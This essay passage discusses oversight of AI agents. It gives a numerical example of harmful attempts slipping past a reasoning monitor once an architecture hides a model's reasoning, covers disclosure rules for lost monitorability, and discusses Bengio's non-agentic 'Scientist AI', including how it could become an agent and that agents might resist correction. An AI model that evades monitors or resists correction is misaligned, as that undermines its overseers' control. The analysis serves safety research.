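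Without it, an assessment can be badly wrong. Suppose a model attempts something harmful 10,000 times a year and the monitor misses 1% of the attempts, so 100 succeed. A new architecture then lets the model carry out half of them without writing anything revealing. If the monitor misses all of those, 5,050 succeed. The monitor still misses only 1% of the other half, so an analyst who kept using that figure for all attempts would underestimate the harm by a factor of about 50. Other safeguards would stop some of the attempts. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that monitors typically review an agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

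The position paper proposes a simpler remedy, much like the rule that Stephens and Round tried in an oil and gas project. A developer that chooses an architecture without monitorable reasoning would explain the decision in the model's system card. If monitorability fell during training, the developer could return to an earlier saved version. Korbak and colleagues would still accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a large improvement in alignment. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice requires developers to file this kind of report with the AI Office, which regulates such models. An explanation written for a finished model comes too late to change it, but a team that knows it will have to write one may consider the alternatives earlier.

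### Starting from a different design

Some researchers would go further and replace AI agents, which companies increasingly build to pursue goals by taking actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without goals of its own. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. This is substitution at the concept stage, because it removes the system's pursuit of goals instead of monitoring it.

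Bengio and his co-authors recognise that such a system might become an agent by accident. For example, if training rewarded it for the effects of its answers, it could learn to give answers that change the world. They therefore propose a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on real-world interactions. They also suggest limiting the system to counterfactual questions, which are about imagined situations that its answers can't influence.

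Even if this worked, users could turn the system back into an agent by asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, having a simple program carry it out, and asking again with the result. The developer could restrict such use, but the restriction would be an added-on protection. Supporters can reply that a system with no goals of its own is still safer than one that might resist correction.

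One commercial objection to Scientist AI is that customers want agents. OpenAI and its rivals compete to build models that complete long tasks alone, and a company that sold only question-answering models would leave that market to others. The proposal partly allows for this, because a Scientist AI could check an agent's planned actions and block the dangerous ones, though this would add a safeguard without removing the hazard. The third proposed use of Scientist AI, as a research tool for building more capable AI safely, depends less on persuading the whole industry to change.

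Nobody yet knows whether a Scientist AI could match the best agents at scientific work, or what it would cost to find out. Higee, the rotating distillation equipment, presented the same difficulty. An AI developer could apply Kletz's remedy by paying for a trial of a non-agentic model from a central budget, without making its next product depend on the result.
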